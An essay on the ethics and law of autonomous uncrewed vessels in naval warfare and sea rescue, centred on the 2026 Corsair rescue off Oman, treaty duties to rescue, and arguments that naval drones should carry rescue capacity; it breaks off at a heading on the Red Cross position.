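# Autonomous Systems in Naval Defence and Sea Rescue: Ethical Limits on Machine Decisions about Life and Death

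## Machines, decisions and duties at sea

Uncrewed vessels are boats, ships and submarines with nobody on board. People steer some remotely, software steers others, and many combine the two. Navies and companies use them, together with uncrewed aircraft, to watch coastlines, look for mines, guard fleets and carry weapons, and lately to pick up people in the water. As software does more of this work, it also plays a part in decisions that captains or coastguard officers used to make about whom to attack, whom to look for and whom to leave. The ethical debate is about how large that part may become.

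Rescue and defence belong in one discussion because the same vessels now do both and because the sea itself is dangerous. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, traced the ethical questions about naval robots to the distinctive character of war at sea. Part of that character is that a sailor who loses a ship is in danger from the water, whatever the enemy does next, while a soldier can often walk away from a wrecked vehicle.

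At around 3 a.m. local time on 9 June 2026, a US Army Apache attack helicopter went down in the sea near Oman with two soldiers aboard. According to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the US military sent a Corsair, a 24-foot (7.3-metre) uncrewed boat made by Saronic. The boat took the soldiers to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. The rescue took about two hours. Navy Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the military chose the boat because it was close and could do the job. Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026) described the rescue as apparently the first of its kind for the US military.

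It is unclear from Hawkins's explanation whether a crewed ship was also within reach. The case is harder if the only vessel close enough to help two people in the water at night is an uncrewed one on its way to another task. A person or software then has to notice them, put their rescue ahead of that task, and keep searching if the first pass finds nothing.

### What the machines do now

Surface vessels vary most. Stone's *Spotlight on sea drones after unmanned rescue of US helicopter crew* describes an American fleet that ranges from five-metre speedboats for reconnaissance of ports and shorelines to larger fast boats that help with targeting and relay communications. Large uncrewed submarines can travel thousands of miles on their own, while small ones do short-range work such as mine detection. Much of this equipment is classified, so outsiders know more about the vessels' range than about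 what their software can decide.

Uncrewed aircraft can search far more water than a boat can, but most cannot lift anyone out of it, so in a rescue they find people and report them for another craft to pick up. In defence, they also carry out strikes. On 12 July 2026 US forces attacked Iranian air defences, coastal radar sites and small boats with crewed aircraft, ships and one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on hitting the target. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) reports that three Corsair sea drones took part and struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base. Central Command called it the first American use of sea drones in combat.

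The same type of boat saved two people in June and carried out an attack in July. *US forces use USVs for first combat operations* (Fabey, 2026) describes the attacking boats as a military variant, so the equipment may not have been identical on both missions. Ukraine had gone further much earlier, with its Magura V5 sea drone sinking several Russian warships and, in December 2024, shooting down a Russian helicopter, as Stone's report notes.

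### The decisions inside a mission

A mission is a series of separate choices, and software can make any one of them while people make the rest.

**Where to search.** Search planners multiply the probability of containment, which is the chance that the missing person is in a given area, by the probability of detection, which is the chance of finding them if they are there. The result is the chance that the search succeeds. Suppose area A has a 60% chance of containing the person, and a boat would have a 50% chance of spotting them there. Area B has a 20% chance of containing them, but its water is calm and the boat would have a 90% chance of spotting them. Searching A has a 30% chance of success and searching B has an 18% chance. With one boat and one hour, the software sends the boat to A. This is the right choice given these probabilities, but it means that nobody will search for the person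 if they are in B.

Software reports a pattern in camera or other sensor data as a person once the pattern's score passes a threshold. A swimmer's head is small and waves often hide it, so a high threshold makes the boat miss swimmers. Lowering the threshold reduces that risk but sends the boat after more buoys and seabirds. In an attack, the same kind of software has to distinguish a combat boat from a fishing boat, or a man at a gun from a man holding on to wreckage.

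**Whom to help first.** A Corsair can carry 1,000 pounds (454 kilograms), which is about five adults. If eight people are in the water, the boat must leave some for a second trip or another vessel. Rescuers have priority rules for such cases, but they wrote those rules for people to apply.

**The decision whether to attack** covers choosing the target and the moment, and breaking off if a civilian vessel gets in the way or the target's crew surrenders.

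**When to stop.** A search ends when it succeeds or when someone concludes that it will not. An attack also has a stopping point, but a one-way attack boat cannot go back for anyone it has put in the water.

All five of these decisions can lead to someone's death, while many other machine decisions, such as trimming the engine or holding a course in open water, seldom do. The danger is obvious in the decision to attack and almost as obvious in the order of rescue. Choosing a search area and deciding to stop look more like administration, so it is easy to hand them to software.

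A disaster in the English Channel is the best evidence against treating them this way. On 23–24 November 2021, over 30 people died trying to cross from France in a small boat. The Cranston Inquiry (2026), a British public inquiry, concluded that the loss of life was avoidable. Britain's HM Coastguard wrongly believed that the boat's passengers were already safe and called off the search, according to The Independent's *UK’s deadliest Channel small boat disaster ‘was avoidable’, inquiry finds*. A French warship about 15 minutes away had failed to respond to the Mayday call. At around 12.30 p.m., a French fishing boat found the first bodies, in water at 13°C. Sky News' *Loss of life was 'avoidable' in deadliest ever Channel migrant boat sinking* (2026) quotes the inquiry's finding that if there had been an adequate search on 24 November, including in daylight, "more lives would've been saved".

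People made that mistake, not software, and the case does not prove that a machine would have done worse. It does show that a single wrong entry in a record can lead rescuers to close the wrong case. A program that matches distress calls to rescued boats could make the same error, with nobody watching the sea at the time.

Cold water killed these people, but the decisions about where to search still settled whether they lived. Most people think it worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, so a planner who misjudges a search may deserve less blame than a gunner who kills. No fleet can look everywhere, and leaving an area unsearched does not always mean abandoning someone. It becomes a life-and-death decision when there is reason to think a person may be there and some means of looking, and whoever or whatever controls those means sends them elsewhere or calls them home.

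### Remote control, autonomy and the loop

Press reports use "autonomous" loosely. *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas* (Kantor, 2026) describes the Corsair as an "AI-powered" autonomous vessel, but according to Hawkins, the military chose the boat for the job. The Corsair can run autonomously or under remote supervision, and readers can't tell from either label which of the five decisions software made on a given night.

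Merchant shipping has a stricter definition of "autonomous". Paragraph 4.2 of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory code for cargo ships from the United Nations' shipping agency, applies the word to processes or equipment designed and verified to, "under specified conditions, determine control action(s) without human intervention". A control action may be gathering information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying out that decision.

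Under this definition, autonomy belongs to a function rather than a whole ship. A vessel may steer itself while a person on shore decides where it goes, and it may detect swimmers by itself while a person decides whether to turn. The definition also limits autonomy to conditions that people have set and tested in advance. Software that works in calm daylight but that nobody has verified for a night storm is not autonomous in the Code's sense when it runs unsupervised in such a storm.

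Remote operation, by contrast, means that people still take part in decisions but run the ship's functions from outside it, usually from a remote operations centre on shore. Carsten Haagensen is an executive at Ocean Infinity, which runs such vessels and so has an interest in reassuring the public about them. Haagensen (2026) writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that "Uncrewed doesn't mean unattended". In his company's coastal surveillance work, a small team on shore oversees several vessels at once and steps in when needed.

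The contrast is less clear in practice, because remote control depends on a communications link that can fail. When it does, IMO expects the ship to enter, where necessary, a "fallback state" that its designers have defined beforehand. Even a remotely controlled boat therefore needs some software that can operate it without a person in the minutes after the connection drops. The designers' choice of fallback matters a great deal if there are people in the water at that moment.

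Military writers describe the human part by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting.

| Position of the person | In a search | In an attack |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Software marks a possible swimmer, and the boat turns only if an operator agrees | Software proposes a target, and the weapon fires only if an operator agrees |
| On the loop | The boat turns by itself, and an operator can call it off | The weapon engages by itself unless an operator stops it in time |
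| Out of the loop | The boat searches, and gives up, with nobody taking part | After launch the weapon selects and strikes a target with nobody taking part |

The two columns differ in what happens when the operator does not answer. A weapon that needs approval then does not fire, which is usually safer for the people in front of it, though not always for the ship it defends. A rescue boat that needs approval waits while the swimmer gets colder. Requiring human approval is thus a precaution in an attack but can be a hazard in a rescue, unless the designers let the boat turn towards a possible survivor before requesting it.

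For cargo ships, the MASS Code nearly rules out the bottom row. Under the Code, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene, and crew or remote operators should always be ready to take over from the software. Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service fall outside the Code, so a navy may use the definition without being bound by the rest.

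### The duty to help

The duty to assist people in peril at sea is far older than these machines. The Cranston Inquiry's *Legal Framework* reproduces the main peacetime texts, and their wording affects what a machine would have to do.

Article 98 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges each state to require the master of a ship flying its flag to assist anyone "found at sea in danger of being lost", and to go "with all possible speed" to people in distress on learning that they need help. The master must act only so far as he can without serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers, and must set out to a rescue only so far as can reasonably be expected of him.

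Both limits change when nobody is on board. There is no crew to endanger, so danger is an excuse only when it threatens the hull, its equipment or anyone the vessel has already picked up. But one can reasonably expect less of a small boat with no ladder and nobody to throw a line. The word "found" is also a problem, because a vessel whose sensors cannot tell a person from a wave finds no one, and so that part of the duty never applies to its master.

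Regulation 33 in chapter V of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) binds masters directly. A master who receives a distress signal from any source, and who is in a position to help, must proceed with all speed. A master who is unable to go, or in the special circumstances considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log and take account of IMO's recommendation to inform the rescue service. Under British law, breaching the regulation is an offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The drafters plainly saw staying away as a decision that someone makes and must explain. The word "considers" also implies someone who can weigh a case, which makes the rule awkward to apply if only a program received the signal.

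Coastal states must maintain rescue services to back up individual ships. Under the Search and Rescue Convention of 1979, they must help anyone in distress, whatever the person's nationality or status. The convention also requires a search to continue, where practicable, until all reasonable hope of rescuing survivors has passed. The rescue coordination centre, the shore office that takes distress calls and directs ships and aircraft to them, normally decides when to end the search. If conditions make the search impracticable while survivors may still be alive, the centre may suspend it and resume when new information justifies that.

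*Rescue at Sea in Armed Conflict* (Opinio Juris, 2025) explains that Article 98 still applies during armed conflict, to warships as well as merchant ships. It also points out that Article 98 imposes its duty through the ship's master, and an uncrewed vessel has no master on board. The IMO fills this gap for cargo ships by providing for a human master in every mode of operation. For naval vessels, it is still undecided who takes the master's place.

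In war, Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 also obliges the parties to a conflict to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. This duty covers the enemy's sailors as well as one's own. It falls on the warring party and not on each ship, so a commander may meet it by sending another vessel. Because the duty extends only to "possible" measures, a captain is not expected to stop for survivors while an enemy submarine is preparing to attack his ship. The moral argument about uncrewed fleets starts from the fact that what is possible also depends on what a navy has brought with it.

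Which of these duties applied to the Apache crew depends on why they were in the water. Central Command said only that the cause was under investigation, while ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members* (2026) attributed the crash to an Iranian drone in its headline and reported President Trump's statement that the military had told him Iran was to blame. If the engine failed, the peacetime duty applies. If Iran shot the helicopter down, there had been an engagement, and Article 18 arguably applies as well. Software that carried out only one of the two duties would have to distinguish these cases, and even headquarters was not ready to state the cause that night.

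### Whom the law of war protects

Article 18 depends on a few terms from the law of armed conflict. The *shipwrecked* are people in peril at sea who take no further part in the fighting, including civilians and aircrew who come down in the water. A person who is out of the fight through wounds, shipwreck or surrender is *hors de combat*, and nobody may attack him unless he starts fighting again. This status can change in seconds. A sailor who was a lawful target while firing from a deck becomes someone to rescue once he is swimming away from the burning ship. His status depends on what he is doing and can still do, so recognising his face or uniform is not enough to determine it.

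*Distinction* is the rule that attackers may aim only at military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Judging proportionality means comparing harm with advantage, which have no common unit, before anyone knows how either will turn out. People who think software could classify targets, as distinction requires, often doubt that it could make this comparison.

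Even classifying a vessel is difficult at sea. An article from the U.S. Coast Guard on rescue after naval battles raises the problem of telling a legitimate military target from a civilian vessel when both may have a similar lifesaving function. The Corsair makes this harder. An Iranian officer who saw one approaching in late July knew that the type had rescued two airmen and had then blown up part of a naval base, but he could not tell from the sight of a small grey boat at speed whether it was on a rescue or an attack.

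### Four views and the questions between them

There are four main views on what autonomous systems at sea may decide. The first, which Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard defend in *Naval robots and rescue*, is that the international community should demand some capacity for search and rescue in any uncrewed vessel meant for war at sea. The second is that a person must make every life-and-death decision, because only a person can grasp what a death means and answer for it. The third, by contrast, is that machines under tight constraints may decide better than people, who tire, panic and take revenge. The fourth is that operator and machine should decide as partners, each supplying what the other lacks and adjusting to the other as the task goes on.

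These four views overlap, and people who share one may still disagree. Two people who both want every naval drone to carry a life raft may disagree about whether software should choose whom the raft reaches first. The views differ on how to rank lives when there is not enough help for everyone, whether a human supervisor can catch a machine's mistakes in the time available, and who is accountable when a vessel with nobody on board attacks someone or sails past people who need rescue.

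## The view that uncrewed vessels must be able to rescue

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard and the military lawyer Rob McLaughlin, who spent more than twenty years in the Royal Australian Navy, begin with equipment. They argue that designers should give any sizeable uncrewed vessel meant for war at sea some capacity to help people in the water, whoever or whatever later gives the order to use it. Someone watching from shore who wants to save a swimmer cannot do so if the boat on the spot has no raft and nothing to climb up. They wrote when people still steered most naval drones remotely, but they expected software to take over more and more of the work.

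### Why sailors rescue their enemies

The argument rests on the reasons for the existing duty of rescue, so its strength depends largely on whether those reasons still apply when one side's ships have no crews. Sparrow and colleagues give four reasons: mutual benefit, the needs of families, hope, and the humanity of the enemy.

The custom of rescue at sea works like mutual insurance and leaves everyone who sails better off. Anyone who goes to sea may end up in the water, where even a healthy person left behind will almost certainly drown or die of exposure. Rescue can save that person's life, and it is usually a small burden on the rescuers because most ships seldom have to carry one out. The burden is also small in war, since letting the crew of a sunken ship drown does little more for victory than taking them prisoner.

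The insurance comparison is also weaker for a navy that sends machines in place of sailors, because it has fewer people who might need rescue and so less reason of its own to keep the custom going. Sparrow and colleagues expect crewed and uncrewed vessels to operate side by side for decades, and they note that troopships and civilian vessels will carry people even if warships do not. This is convincing for a war between similar fleets, but less so for one in which only one side's sailors stay ashore.

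The other reasons hold even then. Families need to know whether missing sailors are alive, and need a body to bury if they are not. These needs best explain why Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention also obliges warring parties to search for the dead. Hope also matters, whatever the result of the search. Sparrow and colleagues regard abandonment as an evil in addition to death, and a sailor who drowns while ships are looking for him is at least spared that.

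Their last reason is that a navy recognises enemy sailors as people when it rescues them. Following Rousseau, they hold that states make war on each other, while individual sailors usually have no personal quarrel. To them, a sailor whose ship has sunk is, ethically, another human being in need. They think that acting on this between battles helps to restrain war as a whole, so a navy that stopped rescuing survivors would weaken that restraint as well as leave people to die.

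### How "all possible measures" can come to nothing

Suppose a frigate sinks an enemy patrol boat and thirty sailors go into the water. Once the fighting has stopped and no other enemy is near, the frigate's captain can lower boats, throw lines and take prisoners, and Article 18 requires his side to do so.

Now suppose an uncrewed boat fired the missile, a hundred miles from any crewed ship. It carries no rafts and nobody can climb aboard. Its commander, on shore, has to consider in good faith what is possible with the information and equipment he has, which is roughly how the International Committee of the Red Cross describes the test in its commentary on the convention. He concludes that nothing is possible, so he has broken no rule when the thirty sailors drown. One could say instead that the duty still exists and the commander has an excuse, but as Sparrow and colleagues note, this makes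 no practical difference to the people in the water.

"Nothing" is a slight overstatement for a vessel with a working radio link, because the commander knows roughly where the missile struck and could pass the position to the enemy or a rescue centre. It is more accurate for a submarine or a boat that has lost contact.

This moves danger from one group to another. A US official quoted in Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) said that uncrewed systems had worked well, particularly in reducing the risk to American personnel. Sparrow and colleagues do not object to reducing that risk, but they object if it means that enemy and neutral survivors lose their chance of rescue. Military necessity cannot justify that loss, because people floating in the water threaten nobody. They also find it ironic that supporters of autonomous weapons often promise fewer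 deaths among non-combatants.

If an uncrewed vessel can help, "all possible measures" includes sending it, and the navy must do so. This gives navies a bad incentive to leave rafts off their vessels, because fitting them creates a duty to rescue. This is why Sparrow and colleagues address designers as well as commanders, and why they want the international community to act before the first few designs set expectations.

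They also think designers are poorly placed to resist that incentive, because designers have little reason to fear ending up in the water and so have little personal stake in the custom. This worries Sparrow and colleagues more than the usual concern about drones, which is that an operator may care less about a person drowning hundreds of kilometres away than about one beside the ship. Weapon designers have nearly always worked far from the fighting, but they used to leave decisions about rescue to a captain who was at sea himself. As design and programming determine more of what a vessel does, designers make some of the choices that captains used to make.

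This is a plausible guess about motives, but Sparrow and colleagues offer no evidence of how naval engineers think. Engineers also build largely what navies order, and navies do send people to sea. Yet Military Times quotes Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, describing medium-sized uncrewed surface vessels in February 2026 as designed for "scouting, screening, and striking", a list that does not include rescue. Sparrow and colleagues encourage designers to imagine that they might have to fight alongside their own machines, but an engineer who did so would still need the navy's agreement to add a raft.

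Having no crew also removes the usual excuse for not attempting a rescue, which is danger to the rescuers. The attempt risks only the vessel and its military usefulness, so Sparrow and colleagues conclude that the obligation to rescue is, if anything, stronger than for a crewed vessel. They allow exceptions, such as when the vessel is protecting a troopship and losing it could lead to deaths elsewhere.

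### Torpedoes, tools and fighting value

Navies have long used mines and torpedoes that cannot help survivors, and cruise missiles cannot help them either. Sparrow and colleagues know of no complaints about this in the case of missiles, and of little if any pressure on the designers of the older weapons to change it. Many strike aircraft can do little more for people in the water than report seeing them. If an uncrewed boat is just a sophisticated torpedo, its designers would seem to have no greater duty to make rescue possible than a torpedo's designers do.

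Sparrow and colleagues accept this for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack. But many uncrewed vessels fire a weapon and are still in the area when the fighting ends and the duty to rescue begins. The history of torpedoes is also weak evidence about such vessels, because until recently only a ship or aircraft with a human commander on board could carry out a rescue, so nobody had reason to ask whether a weapon should be able to.

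This reply works for a boat that launches missiles and sails home, but it doesn't help people left in the water by a one-way drone. The use of such drones is spreading. According to Military Times, US Central Command announced plans in August 2026 for a multinational task force that will use one-way attack drones above, on and below the sea.

Other opponents say that rescue is a duty of the people fighting, and that uncrewed vessels are only their tools. On this view, warring parties must search for survivors but need not use the equipment that sank the ship. Sparrow and colleagues can accept that machines have no duties. Lifeboats have none either, but ships carry them so that people can meet their own duties. If people fight mainly with machines, they will need machines that can help survivors.

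Sparrow and colleagues also give a bolder answer, which is that the duty falls in practice on vessels and their captains, because an individual sailor can do almost nothing alone. Some legal scholars want to classify larger uncrewed craft as vessels, partly because a state's vessels enjoy sovereign immunity, which protects them from interference by other states. A navy that claims this protection for its drones would struggle to deny that they also have a vessel's obligations. This argument is stronger against governments than against philosophers, because it depends on what a government has already claimed.

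The remaining objection concerns cost and combat effectiveness. Rescue equipment makes a vessel heavier, slower, more expensive and perhaps less reliable. Stopping to use it may let the enemy find and track the vessel. If the vessel is less effective as a weapon, sailors it was supposed to protect may also die.

Sparrow and colleagues reply that the ethics of war exists to forbid some things that would help a side to win, so the fact that a rule makes winning harder is no objection to it. This is correct, but it does not settle how much fighting capability a navy should give up. Under the law, a commander may consider the military capability that a rescue would put at risk. The answer probably depends on the kind of help, because sending a position reduces a vessel's fighting capability far less than making room for survivors on board.

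Small craft are a problem for the whole proposal. Sparrow and colleagues limit their strongest claim to systems that remain in an area and are "over a certain tonnage", but do not specify the tonnage. They consider rescue equipment less important when a small boat's operators are on a crewed ship nearby, since that ship could presumably rescue people. That reasoning does not cover small boats that travel far from any crewed ship. A navy could stay under almost any size limit by buying more small boats, and the US Navy's 2026 guidance, as Military Times reports it, already calls for surface drones that are expendable and easy to replace.

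A rule for the whole force would deal with this better than a rule for each vessel, and Article 18 already binds the warring party as a whole. A commander who sends ten small boats against a crewed ship might therefore have to send an eleventh carrying rafts, or arrange for other help to reach the survivors in time.

### Submarines and the Laconia Order

Rescue was a problem for crewed submarines long before uncrewed ones existed. In September 1942, Allied forces attacked a U-boat that was rescuing survivors of a German attack on the British steamer *Laconia*. Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, then forbade them to carry out rescues. This instruction, known as the Laconia Order, was one of the issues in his war crimes trial at Nuremberg.

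The defence argued that a submarine's safety came before rescue. Submarines have little room and small crews, and they depend on staying hidden. As Sparrow and colleagues record, the tribunal accepted that Dönitz had forbidden rescue, but did not base his sentence on "his breaches of the international law of submarine warfare".

In its wording, the tribunal took for granted that he had broken the law, so this was not an exemption. The rules of the time required a submarine to put the crew and passengers of a merchant ship in a place of safety before sinking it. The judges reasoned that a commander who could not do so had to let the ship go. They did not base his sentence on these breaches, largely because Britain and the United States had also ordered attacks on shipping without warning.

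In the example of the thirty sailors, the lack of any means of rescue removed the duty to rescue, but under the rule for merchant ships it removed the right to attack. If that rule binds uncrewed submarines, a submarine that has no way of making people safe may not sink an ordinary merchant ship. The rule does not protect the crew of a warship, so Sparrow and colleagues' proposal matters most for them.

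Their replies are weaker for submarines. They suggest that an uncrewed submarine may have a greater duty to rescue than a crewed one, because it has no crew to lose and its owner can more easily accept its loss. But stealth is most of its military value, and any signal it sends may reveal where it is. Operators also cannot steer it in real time underwater, so they may not learn that anyone needs help.

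Sparrow and colleagues suggest that an uncrewed submarine could release flotation devices without surfacing, though this would still reveal roughly where it had been. In a different context, they also mention small transmitters that a submarine leaves behind to send a short burst of data once it has gone. A navy could use the same method to report survivors or inflate a raft after a delay. An hour's delay might be acceptable in the Gulf, but it could kill people in water as cold as the Channel was in November 2021. There is therefore still a case that submarines have some duty to help, but the help they can give without losing their value as weapons is slower and less certain.

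### Reporting, rafts and taking people aboard

Sparrow and colleagues describe three capacities that designers might provide, and they do not expect every craft to have all of them.

Reporting is the least demanding of the three. The vessel recognises that there are, or probably are, survivors and sends their position to other forces nearby, including neutral or enemy forces. Even a highly autonomous vessel needs some communications link to receive its mission, and many already carry sensors that can detect some objects in the water. A single swimmer is very difficult to spot, but a life raft or a jacket with a light is easier. According to Sparrow and colleagues, reporting is the only one of the three that anyone could plausibly require of uncrewed aircraft.

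A report does little good if nobody can come, so surface and underwater vessels might also launch life rafts, flotation devices and other supplies to keep people alive until help arrives. This equipment would probably make the vessels larger, but crewed ships must carry it too.

The most ambitious capacity is taking people aboard, as prisoners if necessary. Sparrow and colleagues thought this was probably still beyond the available technology and would suit only very large craft, such as a surface vessel meant to replace a corvette (a small warship). Survivors might seize or sabotage the vessel, and only other survivors could treat the wounded.

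### Drones that can only watch

At Europe's sea borders, much depends on who receives a report of a boat in distress. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, watches the central Mediterranean with aeroplanes and drones. A drone can follow an overcrowded boat for hours, but it cannot pick anyone up. Frontex maintains that its flights save lives. It says it alerts the responsible national rescue coordination centres when it sees a boat in distress, and broadcasts a general distress call if the danger is immediate.

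Human Rights Watch and other critics accept that the drones find boats, but argue that the drones' alerts have helped the Libyan coastguard to intercept people and return them to detention and abuse. They want Frontex to treat more of these boats as being in distress and to give their positions to rescue charities' ships, which may be closer.

Both accounts may be accurate. An agency can report every boat it sees to the proper office and still leave the people on board worse off than if it had messaged the nearest ship. Sparrow and colleagues would have a naval drone alert other forces nearby, whichever side they are on. A rule that required only "a report" would let the operator do much less, because it could choose a recipient that was slow to respond or that the survivors had good reason to fear.

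Drones also make it harder to claim not to have known that a boat was in distress. A ship over the horizon that never hears of a sinking boat has no duty towards it, but an agency that has watched the boat on video for an hour knows that it needs help, even if the agency has no vessel on the water to send.

### The Corsair rescue off Oman

Although the Corsair is far smaller than a corvette, one took the two Army aviators aboard off Oman in June 2026, but a helicopter had to finish the rescue. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026) credits US Naval Forces Central Command and the 82nd Airborne Division with leading the effort. It lists Task Force 59, the naval unit that operates the Corsair, only among the supporting units.

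Reports differ on how much the boat did by itself:

- AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* reports that military officials told American media of "an operator piloting from afar".
- SlashGear's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas With No Crew* stresses the boat's artificial intelligence, but adds that human operators sent it to the crash site and must still guide it.
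- DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026) calls the boat autonomous and suggests that its all-round day and night sensors "likely helped" to find the soldiers, which is the outlet's own inference.
- OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, goes furthest and describes the boat as having "autonomously located and rescued" the pilots. The entry carries a label saying that AI generated the text.

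AFP's account deserves the most weight because it alone among the four attributes the steering to military officials, though at second hand. The OECD entry is not evidence of autonomy, since its description appears to be a software-generated summary of press reports. Most likely, a person chose the boat, sent it and steered it for at least the important part of the rescue. Software may have held the course on the way there. gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue* notes that details of the operation "remain limited".

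It is also unclear who or what found the two men. According to TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*, Central Command confirmed that an uncrewed vessel "found and rescued" them. That could mean that software recognised the men in the water, that an operator saw them on a screen, or that the boat went to a position the crew or another aircraft had already sent.

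Even the time of the rescue is uncertain. Nextgov puts the crash at around 7.30 p.m. Eastern time on 8 June, which roughly matches the local time of 3 a.m. given in a Reuters report carried by MarineLink. But Central Command's statement gives 7.33 p.m. as the time of the rescue, as does CBS News' *U.S. Apache helicopter shot down by Iran, Trump says*. If Central Command is right, the helicopter came down at about 1.30 a.m. in Oman and the boat picked up the crew in darkness two hours later. If the other reports are right, the boat picked them up at about 5.30 a.m., around sunrise. Anyone judging the boat's sensors from this rescue would need to know whether it happened in darkness.

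A remotely steered boat that carries two people to a helicopter supports Sparrow and colleagues' claim that uncrewed vessels should be able to help, because the claim does not depend much on who steers. They were too cautious about size, at least for short transfers in which another craft takes over. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told AFP that the rescue was a surprise because these boats do surveillance and are not necessarily equipped for search and rescue. If a boat not designed for rescue can do it, some rescue capacity may cost much less than opponents fear.

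But this rescue did not test the doubts Sparrow and colleagues raised about whether uncrewed vessels could take people aboard, because they had the wounded and captured in mind. The two soldiers were on the same side as the operator, so they had no reason to seize the boat. President Trump described them as uninjured, and a helicopter was available to take them, so they did not need treatment on board. Nobody on the boat could have pulled an unconscious sailor aboard.

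A Corsair may since have helped in another rescue. The Daily Jagran's *No Sailor, No Cockpit* relays a Reuters report that one helped recover the pilot of an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the case, and the available account does not describe the boat's role in detail.

In both cases the Americans were saving their own people, and a navy has a strong practical reason to equip its boats for that. It has less self-interest in rescuing the enemy, but the duty in Article 18 covers them too. The Apache rescue makes it harder for the US Navy to claim that its small boats cannot help anyone else. If a Corsair sank an Iranian patrol vessel in an attack like the one at Bandar Abbas, that rescue suggests that another Corsair nearby could take at least two of the survivors aboard. "All possible measures" would then include sending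 it, provided that the fighting had stopped and the boat was not needed to protect lives elsewhere.

### Crewless merchant ships

The same question arises in simpler form for cargo ships in peacetime. A crewless freighter may be the nearest ship to a sinking fishing boat, and it may have no cabins, food, water or toilets because it was not designed for people to live on.

In *(No) Help in Sight?*, Jason Halog of the German Aerospace Center argues that the duty to assist in Article 98 of the Law of the Sea Convention implies a duty to prepare. He treats the duty to assist as one of due diligence, so a state must take all necessary and appropriate measures to fulfil it. A master's ability to help in an emergency depends on what is already on board, such as recovery gear, food and medical supplies. If nobody had to prepare, rescue would generally be impossible and the rule would have no effect.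 Halog concludes that states cannot read the rule this way, because they must interpret treaties in good faith. A state that lets its ships sail without reasonable preparations therefore fails in its duty, even before anyone is in distress.

Sparrow and colleagues considered a similar reading of "all possible measures", but gave it only limited weight because navies had long used torpedoes and mines without any such duty. This difficulty does not apply to Halog's argument, because merchant ships have no tradition of sailing without rescue equipment, and the SOLAS convention on safety at sea already requires them to have plans and procedures for recovering people from the water.

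Halog also reports the contrary view, citing the legal scholars Ringbom, Veal and Tsimplis and a position paper from the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers. They rely on Article 98 requiring a master to do only what can reasonably be expected of him. They argue that less can be expected of a crewless ship than of a crewed one, and perhaps no rescue at all, because nobody is on board to pull people out of the water or look after them.

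The two sides disagree about whether to judge what is reasonable by the ship as its owner built it or by the ship a responsible owner would have built. The first standard rewards owners for being unprepared, because they can reduce their duty to rescue by leaving out rescue equipment. Halog's reading is better on this point because it uses the second standard, under which leaving out the equipment is itself a failure.

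This view does not imply that every crewless ship must match a crewed one. Halog thinks designers could give a crewless ship a way for survivors to climb aboard and an emergency room with food, water and basic medical supplies, and that the ship could then carry them to shore. He accepts that it could not offer care from trained medical staff. He thinks people resist these measures mainly because of their cost, and he holds that purely commercial considerations cannot outweigh the duty to save lives.

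That conclusion is too hasty, because even Halog asks only for reasonable preparations, and what is reasonable depends partly on cost. Crewed cargo ships, for example, do not have to carry surgeons. An owner could also point out that a crewless ship keeps sailors out of danger. But a ladder and a heated room would add little to the cost of an ocean-going freighter, and keeping sailors ashore does not help the people on the fishing boat.

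Chapter 21 of the MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026, is closer to Halog's view. Under it, the master should comply with the SOLAS rules on helping people in distress, and the ship and its remote operations centre should have a ship-specific plan that enables the master to do so. People should be able to use the rescue equipment safely with no crew present. The ship should also be able to accommodate survivors safely until they reach a place of safety, and they should have information and a way to talk to the remote operations centre.

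Halog worked from a draft of January 2026, and the adopted Code is firmer in one respect. The Code sets goals, "functional requirements" that a ship must meet to achieve them, and "expected performances" that describe in more detail what each requirement involves. Equipment that works without a crew and accommodation for survivors were expected performances under the requirement for a plan in the draft, but each is now a functional requirement of its own. This strengthens Halog's conclusion that passing on a distress signal is not enough and that IMO expects a crewless ship to take people aboard.

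However, the chapter does not settle the legal dispute. The plan is for helping people when the master is "obligated to do so", so a lawyer can still argue that a particular crewless ship has no such obligation. The equipment requirement covers gear "provided on board" without listing what that gear must be, although a footnote refers to the SOLAS regulation and guidelines on recovering people from the water. The Code leaves the details to each flag state, and it is voluntary. It is also written for large ships. IMO only invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable" to vessels under 500 gross tonnage, and a commercial boat the size of the Corsair would be far below that limit.

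## The view that a person must make life-and-death decisions

For those who hold that a person must make life-and-death decisions, who orders the release of a raft from an uncrewed boat matters more than whether the boat carries one. They have developed their case mainly for weapons that pick their own targets, and they argue from the law of war, from dignity and from responsibility. These arguments rule out different machines, so a weapon that is acceptable under one may be unacceptable under another.

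### The Red Cross position on autonomous weapons

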